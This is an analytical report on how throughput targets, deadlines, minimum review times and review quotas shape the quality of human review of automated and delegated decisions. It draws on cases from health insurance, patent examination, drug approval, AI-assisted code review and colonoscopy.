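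Free-text reasons can still be useful when somebody reads them. In *Cranky comments*, Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2019) examined what clinicians wrote when overriding alerts in a hospital system. The number of comments was a poor guide to which alerts were faulty. A simple search for irritated words worked considerably better, because clinicians often complained when an alert made no sense. A hospital that discouraged these overrides would have fewer complaints to read and might leave faulty alerts running longer.

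## Whether throughput targets discourage disagreement

Disagreeing with a system usually takes a reviewer longer than agreeing with it, because she has to find the fault, make sure she is right and often write to somebody, instead of just pressing a button. If her manager counts closed cases, every override makes her look slower.

### What an override costs in closed cases

Suppose a reviewer takes six minutes on average to read a file and confirm the decision, and 21 minutes to read one and override it. Each override takes as long as three and a half confirmations. If a target leaves her m minutes per case, a confirmation takes t₁ and an override t₂, she can meet the target only if her override rate is no higher than

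(m − t₁) / (t₂ − t₁).

In an eight-hour day, this gives:

| Target (cases per day) | Minutes per case | Highest possible override rate |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 8.0 | 13.3% |
| 70 | 6.9 | 5.7% |
| 75 | 6.4 | 2.7% |
| 80 | 6.0 | 0% |

The careful reviewer in the earlier example overrides 5% of decisions, so she could meet a target of 70 but not one of 75. A throughput target can therefore limit disagreement as tightly as naviHealth's target for nursing-home stays, even though disagreement isn't part of the target. Raising the target by only a seventh, from 70 to 80, leaves her no time for overrides.

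She can also meet the target by working late or by reading less of each file. If she saves a minute on every file, she can close 80 cases and still override 6.7% of them, but she will probably notice fewer errors. The multitask model predicts this shift of effort away from work that isn't counted.

### The capacity condition

Reviewers have to make these choices when there is more work than time. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, gives the condition for proper review as

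V × L ≤ C,

where V is the number of outputs that need review in a given period, L the time it takes to review one properly, and C the time the reviewers have. Ten reviewers working eight hours have 80 hours between them, enough for 400 cases at 12 minutes each. If 600 cases arrive, the reviewers need 120 hours. They must then leave a third of the cases unreviewed or give each one eight minutes.

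A throughput target can help if reviewers waste part of the day, because it may lead them to spend more of that time reviewing. Once they are fully occupied, they can close more cases only by giving each one less time than it needs.

L also depends on how often reviewers disagree, because Naito includes in it the work that follows a judgment, such as drafting a reasoned rejection. A manager who measures review times while staff are approving nearly everything will underestimate how long proper review takes, and may then set a target that keeps the approval rate that high.

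The organisation may not notice that its reviewers are overloaded, because it mostly learns of the errors they catch. Suppose a system makes 40 errors in 1,000 decisions and reviewers catch 30 of them. The volume then doubles to 2,000 decisions with 80 errors, and the same reviewers, now in a hurry, still catch 30. The organisation sees as many errors as before, but the number its reviewers miss has risen from 10 to 50.

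Hiring more reviewers may not solve the problem for long. If V × L grows by 30% a year, doubling C delays the shortage by only about 2.6 years. Naito therefore proposes limiting how much work enters review. That argument concerns fields where anyone can submit work, such as patents and court filings. Naito calls the condition an uncalibrated hypothesis. The arithmetic applies to any group of reviewers, but few organisations know what L is.

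### Four minutes for a prior authorization

Cigna, an American health insurer, gave its doctors a monthly figure that depended on how fast they worked. Debby Day joined the company in 2005 as a medical director, a doctor who decides whether the insurer will pay for treatment. Cigna's nurses could approve requests themselves, but many states require a doctor to refuse them, so the nurses sent Day those they wanted to refuse or were unsure about.

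Rucker and Armstrong (2024) report in *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her to Review Patients' Cases Too Quickly* that the nurse had often already written a refusal by the time a doctor saw such a request. A doctor who agreed could paste in the text and move on. Day and another former medical director said people at Cigna called this "click and close".

Day said the nurses' files increasingly contained mistakes. One nurse had entered the mother's name as the patient's in a request to assess a newborn for epilepsy. Another recommended refusing a neck ultrasound as unnecessary, when the patient had injured a hip. Day found these errors because she read the records, and she closed fewer cases than many of her colleagues.

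Cigna sent more than 70 medical directors a dashboard, a spreadsheet of each doctor's output, which let them compare themselves with one another. Rucker and Armstrong obtained the dashboards for January and February 2022. Each type of case had a "handle time", which was four minutes for a prior authorization, four and a half for a hospital discharge decision, and between two and five for most drug requests.

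The dashboard also gave each doctor a percentage, and Cigna would not tell the reporters how it calculated it. They tried a formula of their own:

score = (cases closed × minutes allotted per case) / minutes worked.

For doctors with several types of case, the formula added up the allotted minutes. It reproduced the scores of 87% of the doctors and came within one or two percentage points for all but one of the others.

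A doctor who handles only prior authorizations and averages six minutes on each closes 80 in an eight-hour day. Each counts as four minutes under the formula, so her total is 320 minutes out of 480, a score of 67%. In October 2020 Cigna put Day on a performance plan that required her to score at least 70%, slightly below the median for medical directors, and warned that it could dismiss her if she failed. If Cigna used the same formula then, a doctor with only prior authorizations would have needed to close 84 a day, averaging about five minutes and 43 seconds on each.

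A target of 70% leaves some time for difficult cases. If the doctor spends four minutes on each of 80 files, she has 40 minutes for each of the other four. But she has to know which four are difficult, and the request for the neck ultrasound presumably looked routine until Day read the records.

Cigna said the handle times were averages of how long its doctors took to reach a decision, while Day and others understood them as maximums. If doctors treat an average as a maximum, they will speed up and the next average will be lower. A company that resets its standard to each new average could keep shortening it without anyone deciding how long a proper review takes.

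Day repeatedly asked her managers how they measured quality. She said that she and others also asked how often Cigna reversed medical directors' decisions on appeal, but nobody would tell them. In a call that Day recorded before she retired in 2022, her supervisor said nobody was asking her to neglect quality, but "we need to get your productivity up".

### Cigna's replies

Cigna disputes much of this account. It said it does not let doctors rubber-stamp a nurse's recommendation, it was unaware of the term "click and close", and Day is a "disgruntled former employee". It also said the percentage was not a productivity score and the reporters' copy of the dashboard was inaccurate, but it would not say what was wrong with the copy. The copy closely fits a simple formula, which would be unlikely if it were inaccurate.

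How Cigna used the score is less certain. The company said the dashboard mainly helped it plan staffing and that doctors' pay did not depend on handle times. But in a 2019 email, Day's boss listed transaction volume among the factors that determined raises, bonuses and stock awards. Rucker and Armstrong describe transaction volume as similar to the score. Cigna later said managers might use the figure to discuss why a doctor differed greatly from her peers. That would be diagnostic use, but Day's managers had gone further by threatening to dismiss her.

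Cigna also argued that a doctor in a hurry would have no reason to refuse requests, because approving everything would be much faster. It said a refusal involves a closer look at the clinical data and a letter, and possibly a senior colleague's review and a call to the patient's doctor. This may well be true when a doctor decides to refuse on her own. But the cases sent to Day often came with a refusal already written, and a second former medical director said that accepting it was far quicker than approving the request. Cigna could settle the point by publishing how long its doctors took to accept nurses' recommended refusals and to reverse them.

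The emails, the dashboards and the performance plan are good evidence that Cigna measured its doctors' speed and pressured at least one of them to work faster. Rucker and Armstrong spoke to only three former medical directors about the dashboard, and nobody has published figures on how many refusals were wrong. The doctors were reviewing recommendations from nurses rather than an algorithm, but a doctor whose software drafts the refusal letter could take the same shortcut of accepting the draft without checking it carefully.

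### Refusals in 1.2 seconds

Cigna had another system in which doctors spent almost no time on a refusal. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, a news service, described PXDX, software that compares the diagnosis on a claim with a list of the tests and treatments Cigna accepts for it. If the two don't match, the software flags the claim, and doctors sign the refusals in batches. One former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to sign 50.

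Internal documents recorded more than 300,000 such refusals in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each, or about 100 hours of doctors' time in total. At four minutes per claim, the same refusals would have taken 20,000 hours, enough work for about 60 full-time doctors over the two months. Cigna's dashboard listed only somewhat more than 70 medical directors, who also had other work.

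Alan Muney, who developed the system, said that reviewing each refusal by hand would have required hiring many more doctors. Former executives said that Cigna had found it cheaper to pay small claims, because processing a refusal in the usual way could cost a few hundred dollars, about as much as many of the bills. In terms of the capacity condition, Cigna had kept V low by paying them without review. With PXDX, it reviewed far more claims by making L almost zero.

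A doctor who doubted one of these refusals would have had to look at the patient's file, and in the four minutes that might take, she could have signed 200 others. Cigna used PXDX to refuse Nick van Terheyden's claim for a $350 blood test, which had confirmed that he lacked vitamin D. In one document, Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal. Van Terheyden did, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, partly because he had no earlier record of a deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer found that it had been necessary.

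Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system was meant to speed up payment for certain routine screenings by automatically approving claims with the right diagnosis codes, and it denied that doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also said that these reviews take place after treatment, so nobody goes without care because of them.

Part of this fits ProPublica's account, since a system can use the same list to approve claims that match it and refuse those that don't. The reporters could not determine how many claims the system approved. Muney said the system identified claims Cigna had a right to refuse, and many of the 300,000 refusals may have been correct, but it is hard to see how a doctor could examine a claim in 1.2 seconds.

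Cigna sent its doctors a monthly scorecard of the PXDX cases they had closed, but ProPublica does not report a target for closing them. Former employees said the doctors saw no patient records in these cases, so the system's design explains the doctors' speed better than pressure from managers does.

### Patent examiners with less time

American patent examiners offer a better test of time pressure, because the patent office gives them less time per application when it promotes them. Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, followed individual examiners through a series of promotions. An examiner at pay grade 7 who works on artificial intelligence gets 45.1 hours per application, and one at grade 14 gets 23.4. For simple tools, the time falls from 19.7 hours to 10.2. The office enforces these times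 through a production quota that it checks every two weeks.

Patent examiners can grant an application faster than they can reject it. The law presumes that an application meets the requirements unless the examiner can explain why it does not. To reject an invention as obvious, an examiner may have to find several older documents and show why a specialist would have combined them. Examiners need to give almost no justification for granting a patent.

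Frakes and Wasserman used data on more than a million applications and about 9,000 examiners. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical field, so an examiner's cases shouldn't become easier when she is promoted. They compare each examiner with herself at other grades and adjust for the year. The yearly adjustment matters because the office's second-pair-of-eyes reviews may have been pushing examiners to reject more during the same period.

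As patent examiners rose from grade 7 to grade 14, their time per application roughly halved and their grant rate rose by 10 to 19 percentage points, depending on how the study adjusted for experience. The average grant rate was 68%. Examiners also searched less for earlier inventions and rejected applications for obviousness less often.

Besides changing the hours, promotion to either of the two highest steps lets examiners sign decisions without a colleague's approval, which could make them more lenient. But the grant rate already rose at the lower steps, where examiners gained no such right. For example, it rose by 3.8 points between grades 7 and 9.

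More grants would be welcome if examiners had been rejecting good inventions at the lower grades. To test this, Frakes and Wasserman looked at inventions whose owners had also applied for patents in Europe and Japan, where patent offices have similar standards but spend more on each application. After a promotion that reduced the time an examiner had for each application, the patents she granted were less likely to also be granted abroad. This suggests that many of the additional grants were mistakes, although foreign examiners can be wrong.

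This study is the most convincing evidence in this section that time pressure changes decisions. It also helps to resolve the argument over Cigna. Time pressure pushes reviewers towards whichever decision takes the least work, which is a grant for a patent examiner and may be a refusal for a doctor with a prepared letter. An agency could time both decisions to find out which one its own target favours. Although the examiners were not checking an algorithm, a reviewer who is would have the same reason to leave a decision alone if finding a fault in it takes hours.

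### Drug approvals just before a deadline

Like a throughput target, a deadline can hurry a reviewer who still has doubts, though it applies to each case separately. The US Food and Drug Administration has target dates for deciding whether to approve medicines. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in *Drug-review deadlines and safety problems* (2008) that drugs approved shortly before these dates were more likely to have serious safety problems later. One of these drugs was the painkiller Vioxx, which came off the market in 2004 because of heart attacks and strokes.

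The FDA objected to the data. Janet Woodcock, its head of drugs, said in CTV News' *FDA deadlines may impact drug safety* that the agency would not approve a drug if it was not ready, and could refuse approval if it had any doubts about safety. Meeting a deadline doesn't in itself require the agency to approve the drug.

Carpenter later admitted mistakes that the FDA had identified, but said that the agency's records also contained errors. The original paper had found severe safety problems in 14% of the drugs approved near a deadline and 3% of the others. The correction narrowed the difference, changing the figures to 15% and 5%, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines, Safety Risks*.

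The FDA published its own count of 314 new drugs. It defined deadline approvals as those made in the last two months of the first review period, which were months 5 and 6 for drugs with priority review.

| | Drugs | Withdrawn for safety | New boxed warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved near the deadline | 88 | 5 (5.7%) | 10 (11.4%) |
| All other approvals | 226 | 6 (2.7%) | 19 (8.4%) |

Withdrawals and boxed warnings, the most prominent safety warnings on drug labels, were both more common after deadline approvals, but neither difference was statistically significant. If deadlines made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed about 19% of the time for withdrawals and about 40% of the time for boxed warnings.

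This does not show that deadlines are harmless, because only 11 of the drugs were withdrawn. A standard calculation from the FDA's figures puts the odds of withdrawal after a deadline approval anywhere from about 0.7 to about 7 times the odds for other drugs. It is also possible that drugs with an uncertain safety record take longer to review. They would then be approved closer to the deadline, and cause more problems, even if nobody felt hurried.

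The evidence on drugs is therefore weaker than the evidence on patents, which tracks the same reviewers as their available time changes. Psychiatric Times quotes Carpenter and colleagues as recommending more reliance on staff and less on deadlines, which means raising C in the capacity condition.

### A company that doubled its programmers' output

Software companies now have a similar problem, because programmers can use AI to write code much faster than their colleagues can check it. A programmer submits each change as a "pull request", and a colleague normally reviews it before the company adds it to the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double productivity within a year. The measure was the number of pull requests each engineer completed per month.

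The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. The total grew 3.1-fold because the company also had more developers, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled.

The share of changes that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share in which a person wrote a comment fell from about 39% to about 21%. Reviews by AI tools rose from about 19% of changes to about 84%. If the company had 100 changes before the target, these figures imply roughly the following:

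| | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed the change and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved it without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |
| All changes | 100 | 310 |

Reviewers commented on more changes in total, but the number of comments grew far less than the amount of code. The median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. Some of these approvals may have followed a careful reading that found no problems. However, it seems unlikely that reviewers had time to read twice as many changes just as closely, especially since the median change also grew from 35 lines to 61.

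The company set its target for the people who wrote the code and did not tell reviewers how many changes to approve. The target also doesn't seem to have directly caused much of the increase in output. Output hardly changed when the company announced the target, but rose after each developer began using AI and continued to rise with use. The case is therefore mainly evidence of what happens when V grows faster than C. An organisation that raises output in one department can put reviewers elsewhere under pressure without setting them a target.

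Reviewers did not simply approve AI-written code. Compared with other changes by the same author in the same month, and adjusting for size, changes labelled as AI-written were about as likely to get a human review, received about 9% more human comments, and took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to completion. The share of all changes that the company accepted also gradually fell from 91% to 85%, though authors may have abandoned some of the rest.

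The company regained its speed by closely reviewing fewer changes. In 2025 the slowest tenth of all changes took 66 hours or more, and this delay shrank again in 2026. But among changes that a person had commented on, the slowest tenth still took about 73 hours or more, up from 63 before the surge.

Open-source projects, which usually have no production target, show a similar decline. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a finding by Duma and colleagues that many AI-generated changes receive no review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public AI research and development projects. People were typically less likely to review changes with traces of AI use, by a median of about eight percentage points, and they wrote fewer comments per thousand lines on all kinds of changes. If reviewers give code less attention even without a quota, volume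 alone may explain much of what happened at the company.

### What flat revert rates can show

Programmers can undo, or revert, a change that causes trouble. At the company He and colleagues studied, reverts made up a slightly smaller share of changes as human review declined. If reviewers had been stopping many changes that would have broken the product immediately, less review should have led to more reverts. The figures are therefore fairly good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality.

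Data on reverts are weaker evidence that the missing reviews were unnecessary. Programmers revert a change only after someone has noticed a problem, and a security flaw or badly organised code can go unnoticed for years. They can also repair a fault with a new change instead of undoing the old one. The number of bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold with AI use, compared with 1.8-fold for all changes, but it is unclear from the data whether the faults were old or new.

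He and colleagues checked this by looking at what code authors did in the week after the company accepted an AI-written change. They were 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix than after other changes, but also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature. The difference between these increases could be due to chance, so the code authors seem to have been busier in general, not just with repairs. He and colleagues call this result only suggestive because the study could not link a fix to the lines it repaired.

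A constant revert rate also means more reverts when there are more changes. If the rate stays at 2% while the number of changes rises from 1,000 to 3,100, programmers undo 62 changes instead of 20. Customers may care more about the number of failures than about the percentage.

If quality did stay the same, it may be because the AI reviewers caught what people used to catch, because people concentrated on the riskiest changes, or because the reviews that disappeared had rarely found serious faults. To distinguish between these explanations, the company could have given a random sample of the unreviewed changes a full human review and counted the faults.

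He and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which changes may go ahead without a person, and to set targets for the coverage and depth of review as well as for output. Coverage is easy to count, but a depth target would probably have to use something like the number of comments or the minutes spent, and a reviewer can raise both without understanding the code.

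## Whether minimum review times produce more careful review

A company that thinks its reviewers are rushing can set a minimum review time. The rule is easy to enforce, but it helps only if reviewers use the extra time to read the file.

### What a reviewer still gains by rushing

A minimum review time of even one minute would rule out reviews too short to be genuine, such as Cigna's batches of refusals, which averaged 1.2 seconds per claim.

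A minimum also reduces the time a reviewer saves by approving a file unread. With a six-minute minimum, she saves no time by skipping a file that takes two minutes to read, so she may as well read it. But if a file takes 15 minutes to read properly, she still saves nine by approving it unread after six. Most of the incentive to skip reading therefore remains for long files, where errors are probably harder to find.

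Even on a short file, reading takes effort and waiting doesn't. She can answer e-mails until the time is up.

### A six-minute minimum in a seven-hour day

Suppose a reviewer has 420 minutes for 70 cases. The 50 easy cases need two minutes each, and the 20 hard ones need 15. Reviewing them all properly takes 400 minutes, so she has 20 minutes to spare.

Suppose a reviewer has to decide 70 cases in a seven-hour day. Fifty are easy and need two minutes each, and 20 are hard and need 15 minutes each. If her employer sets a six-minute minimum without lowering the daily target, the easy cases take 300 minutes, 200 of which she spends waiting. She has 120 minutes left for the hard cases, or six minutes each, which is nine fewer than they need. Every file complies with the rule, and the average time per case rises from 5.7 minutes to six.

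| Minimum | Minutes on the easy cases | Of which waiting | Minutes available for each hard case |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 | 15 (with 20 left over) |
| 2.4 minutes | 120 | 20 | 15 |
| 4 minutes | 200 | 100 | 11 |
| 6 minutes | 300 | 200 | 6 |

A minimum of up to 2.4 minutes does no harm here, because it only uses up the 20 spare minutes. Each minute added beyond that leaves 2.5 fewer minutes for each hard case.

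The harm comes from combining the minimum with a throughput target. If the reviewer could take as long as she needed, the 70 cases would take ten hours, and the employer would need ten reviewers for work that seven could do before.

A reviewer who wants to do her job properly might game the rule by opening an easy file and a hard one together, then reading the hard one while the clock runs on the easy one. Her 200 minutes of waiting would more than cover the 180 minutes lost from the hard cases. A careless reviewer could use the same trick to keep ten files open and read none of them.

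The employer could instead require a minimum average over the day. An average of 5.5 minutes would let this reviewer work as she did before. But she could also leave one file open over lunch to make up for dozens that she closed in seconds.

### How long doctors look for polyps

The best-measured parallel is colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a flexible camera to the far end of the large bowel and inspects the lining while slowly withdrawing it. She is looking for small growths called polyps, especially adenomas, the kind that can turn into cancer. Like someone reviewing an algorithm's decisions, she is searching for something that is usually absent, and her employer can easily time her but can't see what she missed.

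In 2002 an American task force recommended that colonoscope withdrawals average at least six to ten minutes when the doctor finds no polyps and takes no samples. Rex (2023), in *Key quality indicators in colonoscopy*, writes that the task force had minimal evidence for this. In an earlier study, the two doctors who missed the fewest adenomas had averaged about eight minutes.

Better evidence came from a practice in Rockford, Illinois, where Barclay and colleagues (2006) timed 12 experienced gastroenterologists for *Colonoscopic withdrawal times and adenoma detection during screening colonoscopy*. The doctors' average withdrawal times ranged from 3.1 to 16.8 minutes when they removed no polyps. Across 2,053 screening patients, doctors who averaged six minutes or more found growths, mostly adenomas, in 28.3% of their patients, compared with 11.8% for the faster doctors. They also found advanced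 growths in more than twice the share of patients. American medical societies responded by setting the recommended minimum at six minutes.

A comparison of 12 doctors can't show that slowing the fast ones down would make them as good as the slow ones. A conscientious doctor may take longer and also know better where to look. If so, a colleague who takes as long but lacks her skill will find little more than before.

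Doctors withdraw the colonoscope faster than recommended when they think nobody is timing them. NEJM Journal Watch, which summarises research for doctors, describes a Swiss hospital that secretly timed seven experienced gastroenterologists. Their median withdrawal took 4.5 minutes when they only inspected the bowel. Rex also cites a study that filmed doctors first without their knowledge and then with it. It found that they generally knew how to examine a bowel well but didn't always do so when they were unaware of the camera.

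### A policy that added minutes and found no more polyps

One institution asked all 42 of its endoscopists, the doctors who perform colonoscopies, to spend at least seven minutes withdrawing the scope in each examination. Sawhney and colleagues (2008), in *Effect of institution-wide policy of colonoscopy withdrawal time*, followed the results over 23,910 colonoscopies. Compliance rose from 65% to almost 100%, but the number of polyps found per colonoscopy, 0.48 at the start, did not rise detectably, either overall or for small, medium or large polyps separately.

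Since 65% of the withdrawals already met the seven-minute standard, the policy could lengthen only about a third of them. Even so, if the added time had helped as much as the difference between Barclay's slow and fast doctors suggests, detection should have risen by roughly a quarter, which would probably have shown up in a study of this size. But many of the short withdrawals may have lasted only a little under seven minutes, in which case the policy added very little time.

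The doctors may have let the minimum time run out, or they may have used the extra time to look again at stretches of bowel they had already examined well. The detection figures would look the same in both cases. Either way, a manager who took the compliance rate as a measure of better examinations would have been misled.

### Longer examinations that did find more

The Rockford doctors had more success when they changed how they worked as well as how long they took. In *Effect of a time-dependent colonoscopic withdrawal protocol on adenoma detection*, Barclay and colleagues (2008) combined a minimum withdrawal time of eight minutes with dedicated inspection techniques. According to NEJM Journal Watch, the target was two minutes for each segment of the colon. The share of patients in whom the doctors found a growth rose from 23.5% to 34.7%. They also found more small growths that were already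 advanced, as one would expect if they were looking more closely.

Doctors who still averaged less than eight minutes found growths in 23.3% of patients, almost exactly the whole group's rate before the change. Those who averaged eight or more reached 37.8%. This suggests that the techniques did little for doctors who didn't also slow down, although the faster doctors may have been worse at detection from the start. The study had no control group and introduced the minimum time and the techniques together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

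Randomised trials give clearer evidence about time. In *Impact of 9-Minute Withdrawal Time on the Adenoma Detection Rate* (2020), 1,027 colonoscopy patients were randomly assigned a nine-minute or six-minute withdrawal, and doctors used a timer to adjust their speed. They found adenomas in 36.6% of patients with the longer withdrawal and 27.1% with the shorter one. The difference was larger for less experienced doctors, who found adenomas in 36.8% and 23.5% of patients respectively.

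*9-Minute Withdrawal Time Improves Adenoma Detection Rate Compared With 6-Minute Withdrawal Time* (Aziz, Haghbin and colleagues, 2023) combined three randomised trials with 2,159 patients in total. Taking nine minutes instead of six to withdraw the colonoscope increased the chance of finding an adenoma by 23%, with a plausible range from 9% to 40%. Extra time can therefore help even when everyone already takes six minutes.

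In a 2024 discussion on ReachMD, a medical education channel, co-author and gastroenterologist Aasma Shaukat recommended at least six minutes and probably eight or nine, but added that "it's not really the time that's crucial".

### What separates the results

The successful programmes most likely worked because they controlled how doctors spent the minutes. A doctor who has two minutes for each segment can't hurry through most of the bowel and then linger at the end until eight minutes have passed. Pacing the withdrawal with a timer has a similar effect. A policy that sets only a total lets the doctor add the time wherever it is easiest.

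Motives may also have mattered. The Rockford doctors chose their target after seeing their own results, while Sawhney's colleagues were following their institution's request. Doctors in a trial know that researchers will look closely at what they find. The trials also compared six minutes with nine, a bigger change than many of Sawhney's doctors had to make, and concentrated on adenomas, whereas Sawhney and colleagues counted all polyps.

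A time target on its own does not always fail. Hsieh, Tseng and Chou (2009), in *Targeting Withdrawal Time to 6 Minutes can Increase Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy*, reported that a single endoscopist found more polyps when aiming for six minutes. The study is weak evidence about a rule for a whole department because it covered only one doctor, who wanted to improve.

Larger studies suggest that the benefit of time tapers off. Khader, Artoul and colleagues (2026), in *Association Between Colonoscopy Withdrawal Time and Adenoma Detection*, analysed 31,780 colonoscopies from seven Israeli units. Doctors found adenomas in 9.3% of examinations with withdrawals under six minutes and 37.6% of those over ten, but part of this difference arises because removing a polyp lengthens the withdrawal.

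To avoid this problem, Khader and colleagues measured each doctor's speed only in examinations where she found no polyp and took no sample. They then compared it with her detection rate across all her patients. The 107 doctors fell into four equal groups by speed:

| Doctors, from fastest to slowest | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|
| Fastest quarter | 14.6% |
| Second quarter | 21.0% |
| Third quarter | 22.2% |
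| Slowest quarter | 23.6% |

Most of the gain comes from moving out of the fastest group, and it levels off after about seven minutes. Doctors with the same average time still differed a good deal.

A company that analyses its own review logs could wrongly conclude that more time helps reviewers catch errors, a mistake that Khader and colleagues avoided. Reviewers spend longer on cases they override because they have to write reasons, and that extra time may come after they have found the fault. A fairer test would compare reviewers by how long they spend on the cases they confirm.

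### From a minimum time to a measure of what doctors find

By 2015 the American societies were relying less on withdrawal time and more on results. Rex explains that studies of longer withdrawals had not consistently shown better detection, so a joint task force preferred the adenoma detection rate as the measure of quality. It raised the minimum for that rate from 20% to 25% of screening patients. A short withdrawal time then served as a possible explanation when a doctor's detection rate was too low. This use of withdrawal time is close to diagnostic, although the detection rate remained a target.

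Unlike an override rate, the detection rate counts only patients whose adenomas a pathologist has confirmed, so a doctor can't raise her rate by removing harmless growths. Because the rate counts patients and not adenomas, she could stop looking carefully after finding one, but Rex knows of only one clear instance of this. He thinks it probably had to do with the American payment system, because those doctors didn't know that anyone was measuring their detection rate. A higher rate also predicts fewer cancers after colonoscopy, with a 3% fall for each additional percentage point in one large study.

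The societies kept the time standard and in 2024 raised it to an average of eight minutes in normal examinations. Only 20 of the 107 doctors in Khader's study met it. The standard applies to a doctor's average, so she can still spend five minutes on an easy examination and 12 on a difficult one.

### Why case files are harder to time

The colonoscopy results overstate how much a minimum time would help reviewers of automated decisions. One reason is that recorded minutes are much weaker evidence of attention when someone is reviewing a case file. A doctor has the bowel on her screen and little else to do while the camera is inside the patient, but a case file can stay open while the reviewer is at lunch.

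Files also vary in length far more than bowels do. The six-minute minimum in the earlier example does harm because some cases need two minutes and others need 15. A minimum based on the average bowel has less of this problem. An organisation could set a longer minimum for longer files, but a long file may contain one decisive page, and a short one may be hard to review because a document is missing.

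The third difference is that the doctor starts without an answer. A reviewer sees the system's recommendation, often before reading anything else, and may spend her six minutes looking for reasons to agree with it. More time won't prevent this unless it also changes how she thinks about the recommendation.

Time still matters. The patent examiners whom Frakes and Wasserman studied granted more doubtful patents as their time allowance shrank. But they could divide that allowance among their tasks, whereas a minimum review time sets how long each file must stay open. Evidence that reviewers need more time therefore supports smaller caseloads more than it supports a minimum time for every case.

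### Pauses after an AI's advice

Short enforced delays can make people more careful with an AI's advice, at least in experiments. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) asked people with university degrees to answer 30 science questions, each with two possible answers. Participants answered each question alone, saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence level, and then made a final choice. After learning the right answer, they rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. The AI was right 71% of the time, and people without it were right 67% of the time.

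In one group, whenever a participant's trust was above 8, she had to wait ten seconds after seeing the AI's answer before she could choose, and a message asked her to consider the advice carefully. When trust was this high, participants in this group were less likely than people in a group without pauses to switch to the AI's answer when it was wrong, and their final answers were more accurate.

Whenever their trust in the AI was low, people in another group waited ten seconds for its answer and saw a message that it was thinking. Srinivasan and Thomason hoped this would stop people from rejecting good advice, but it made little difference. Both delays lasted ten seconds, but only the first, which came after the advice, gave people something to think about while they waited. The delays also had opposite aims, so the experiment isn't a clean comparison of waiting before and after advice.

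The result for the first pause is encouraging but modest. Each group had only about 30 people, and the request to think carefully may have helped as much as the delay. Participants also earned a bonus for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right, which few claims reviewers do. The pauses came only when trust was high, while a minimum review time applies to every file.

That last difference may be important. In a related experiment, Srinivasan and Thomason showed people reasons why the AI might be wrong. The reasons helped when they appeared only at moments of high trust, but were less useful when they appeared on every question. When the AI was overconfident, people whose trust was high did worse with constant counter-arguments than with none. If reviewers get used to pauses in the same way, they will soon ignore a delay that applies to every case.

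Timing the pauses well would be hard outside a laboratory. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five ways of estimating trust from people's earlier interactions with the AI, and none reliably identified when trust was high. An employer could ask reviewers to rate their trust after every case, but reviewers who noticed that high ratings led to pauses would have a reason to give lower ones.

An organisation can also slow reviewers down by having them give their own answer before they see the system's advice. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) cites earlier evidence that people rely less on bad advice when they work in this order. The extra time goes into forming a judgment. A hurried reviewer could still type a careless first answer, though a supervisor could compare it with the final one.

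Participants in these experiments spent seconds on each question and had agreed to take part. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether claims reviewers or people who label data for AI companies would read or idle during a six-minute minimum, month after month. To find out, an employer could record which pages reviewers open and when, and plant a few known errors deep in the files. If review times rise but reviewers catch no more of the planted errors, the extra minutes are probably wasted.

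### Deadlines without minimums

No American law or bill seems to set a minimum time for reviewing a health insurance claim, although a provision in a single state would be easy to miss. States more often limit how long an insurer may take and who may refuse a request. A chart of prior-authorization laws from the NAIC, the association of American insurance regulators, lists California's deadline as five business days, or 72 hours for urgent requests. In Arkansas, only a physician licensed in the state may refuse a request.

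A doctor can meet a five-day deadline and still spend only ten seconds on the file, since the request can wait in a queue for the rest of the time. If the law also required a minimum review time, the deadline would prevent an insurer with too few doctors from letting requests pile up while each doctor took the required minutes. The insurer would have to hire more doctors, send fewer requests to review, or approve some of them automatically.

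## Whether review quotas and sampled quality scores find errors

A second person who rereads a file can sometimes tell whether the reviewer noticed anything in it, which can't be learned from how long the review took. Organisations arrange this rereading in two main ways. Some require reviewers to recheck a set share of one another's cases, say 5% a month. Others have an auditor check a sample of each reviewer's decisions and give her an accuracy score. Both arrangements fix how many cases people reread, but how many errors they find also depends on which cases they pick and whether they report the mistakes they see.

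### Fifty cases out of a thousand

Suppose reviewers have closed 1,000 cases and got 40 of them wrong. Of these cases, 600 were easy and contain 6 errors, while 400 were hard and contain 34. A 5% quota requires colleagues to recheck 50 cases. Treating each draw as independent gives these results:

| Cases rechecked | Errors reported on average | Chance of reporting none |
|---|---|---|
| 50 at random | 2 | 13% |
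| 50 easy ones | 0.5 | 61% |
| 50 hard ones | 4.25 | 1% |
| 50 at random, but the checker misses or hides half the errors | 1 | 36% |
| 50 easy ones, with the same checker | 0.25 | 78% |

Checkers meet the quota in every row. A checker may pick easy cases because they are quicker and she has her own work to clear, not because she is hiding anything. But a manager who scales up her results to all 1,000 cases will expect about 10 errors instead of 40.

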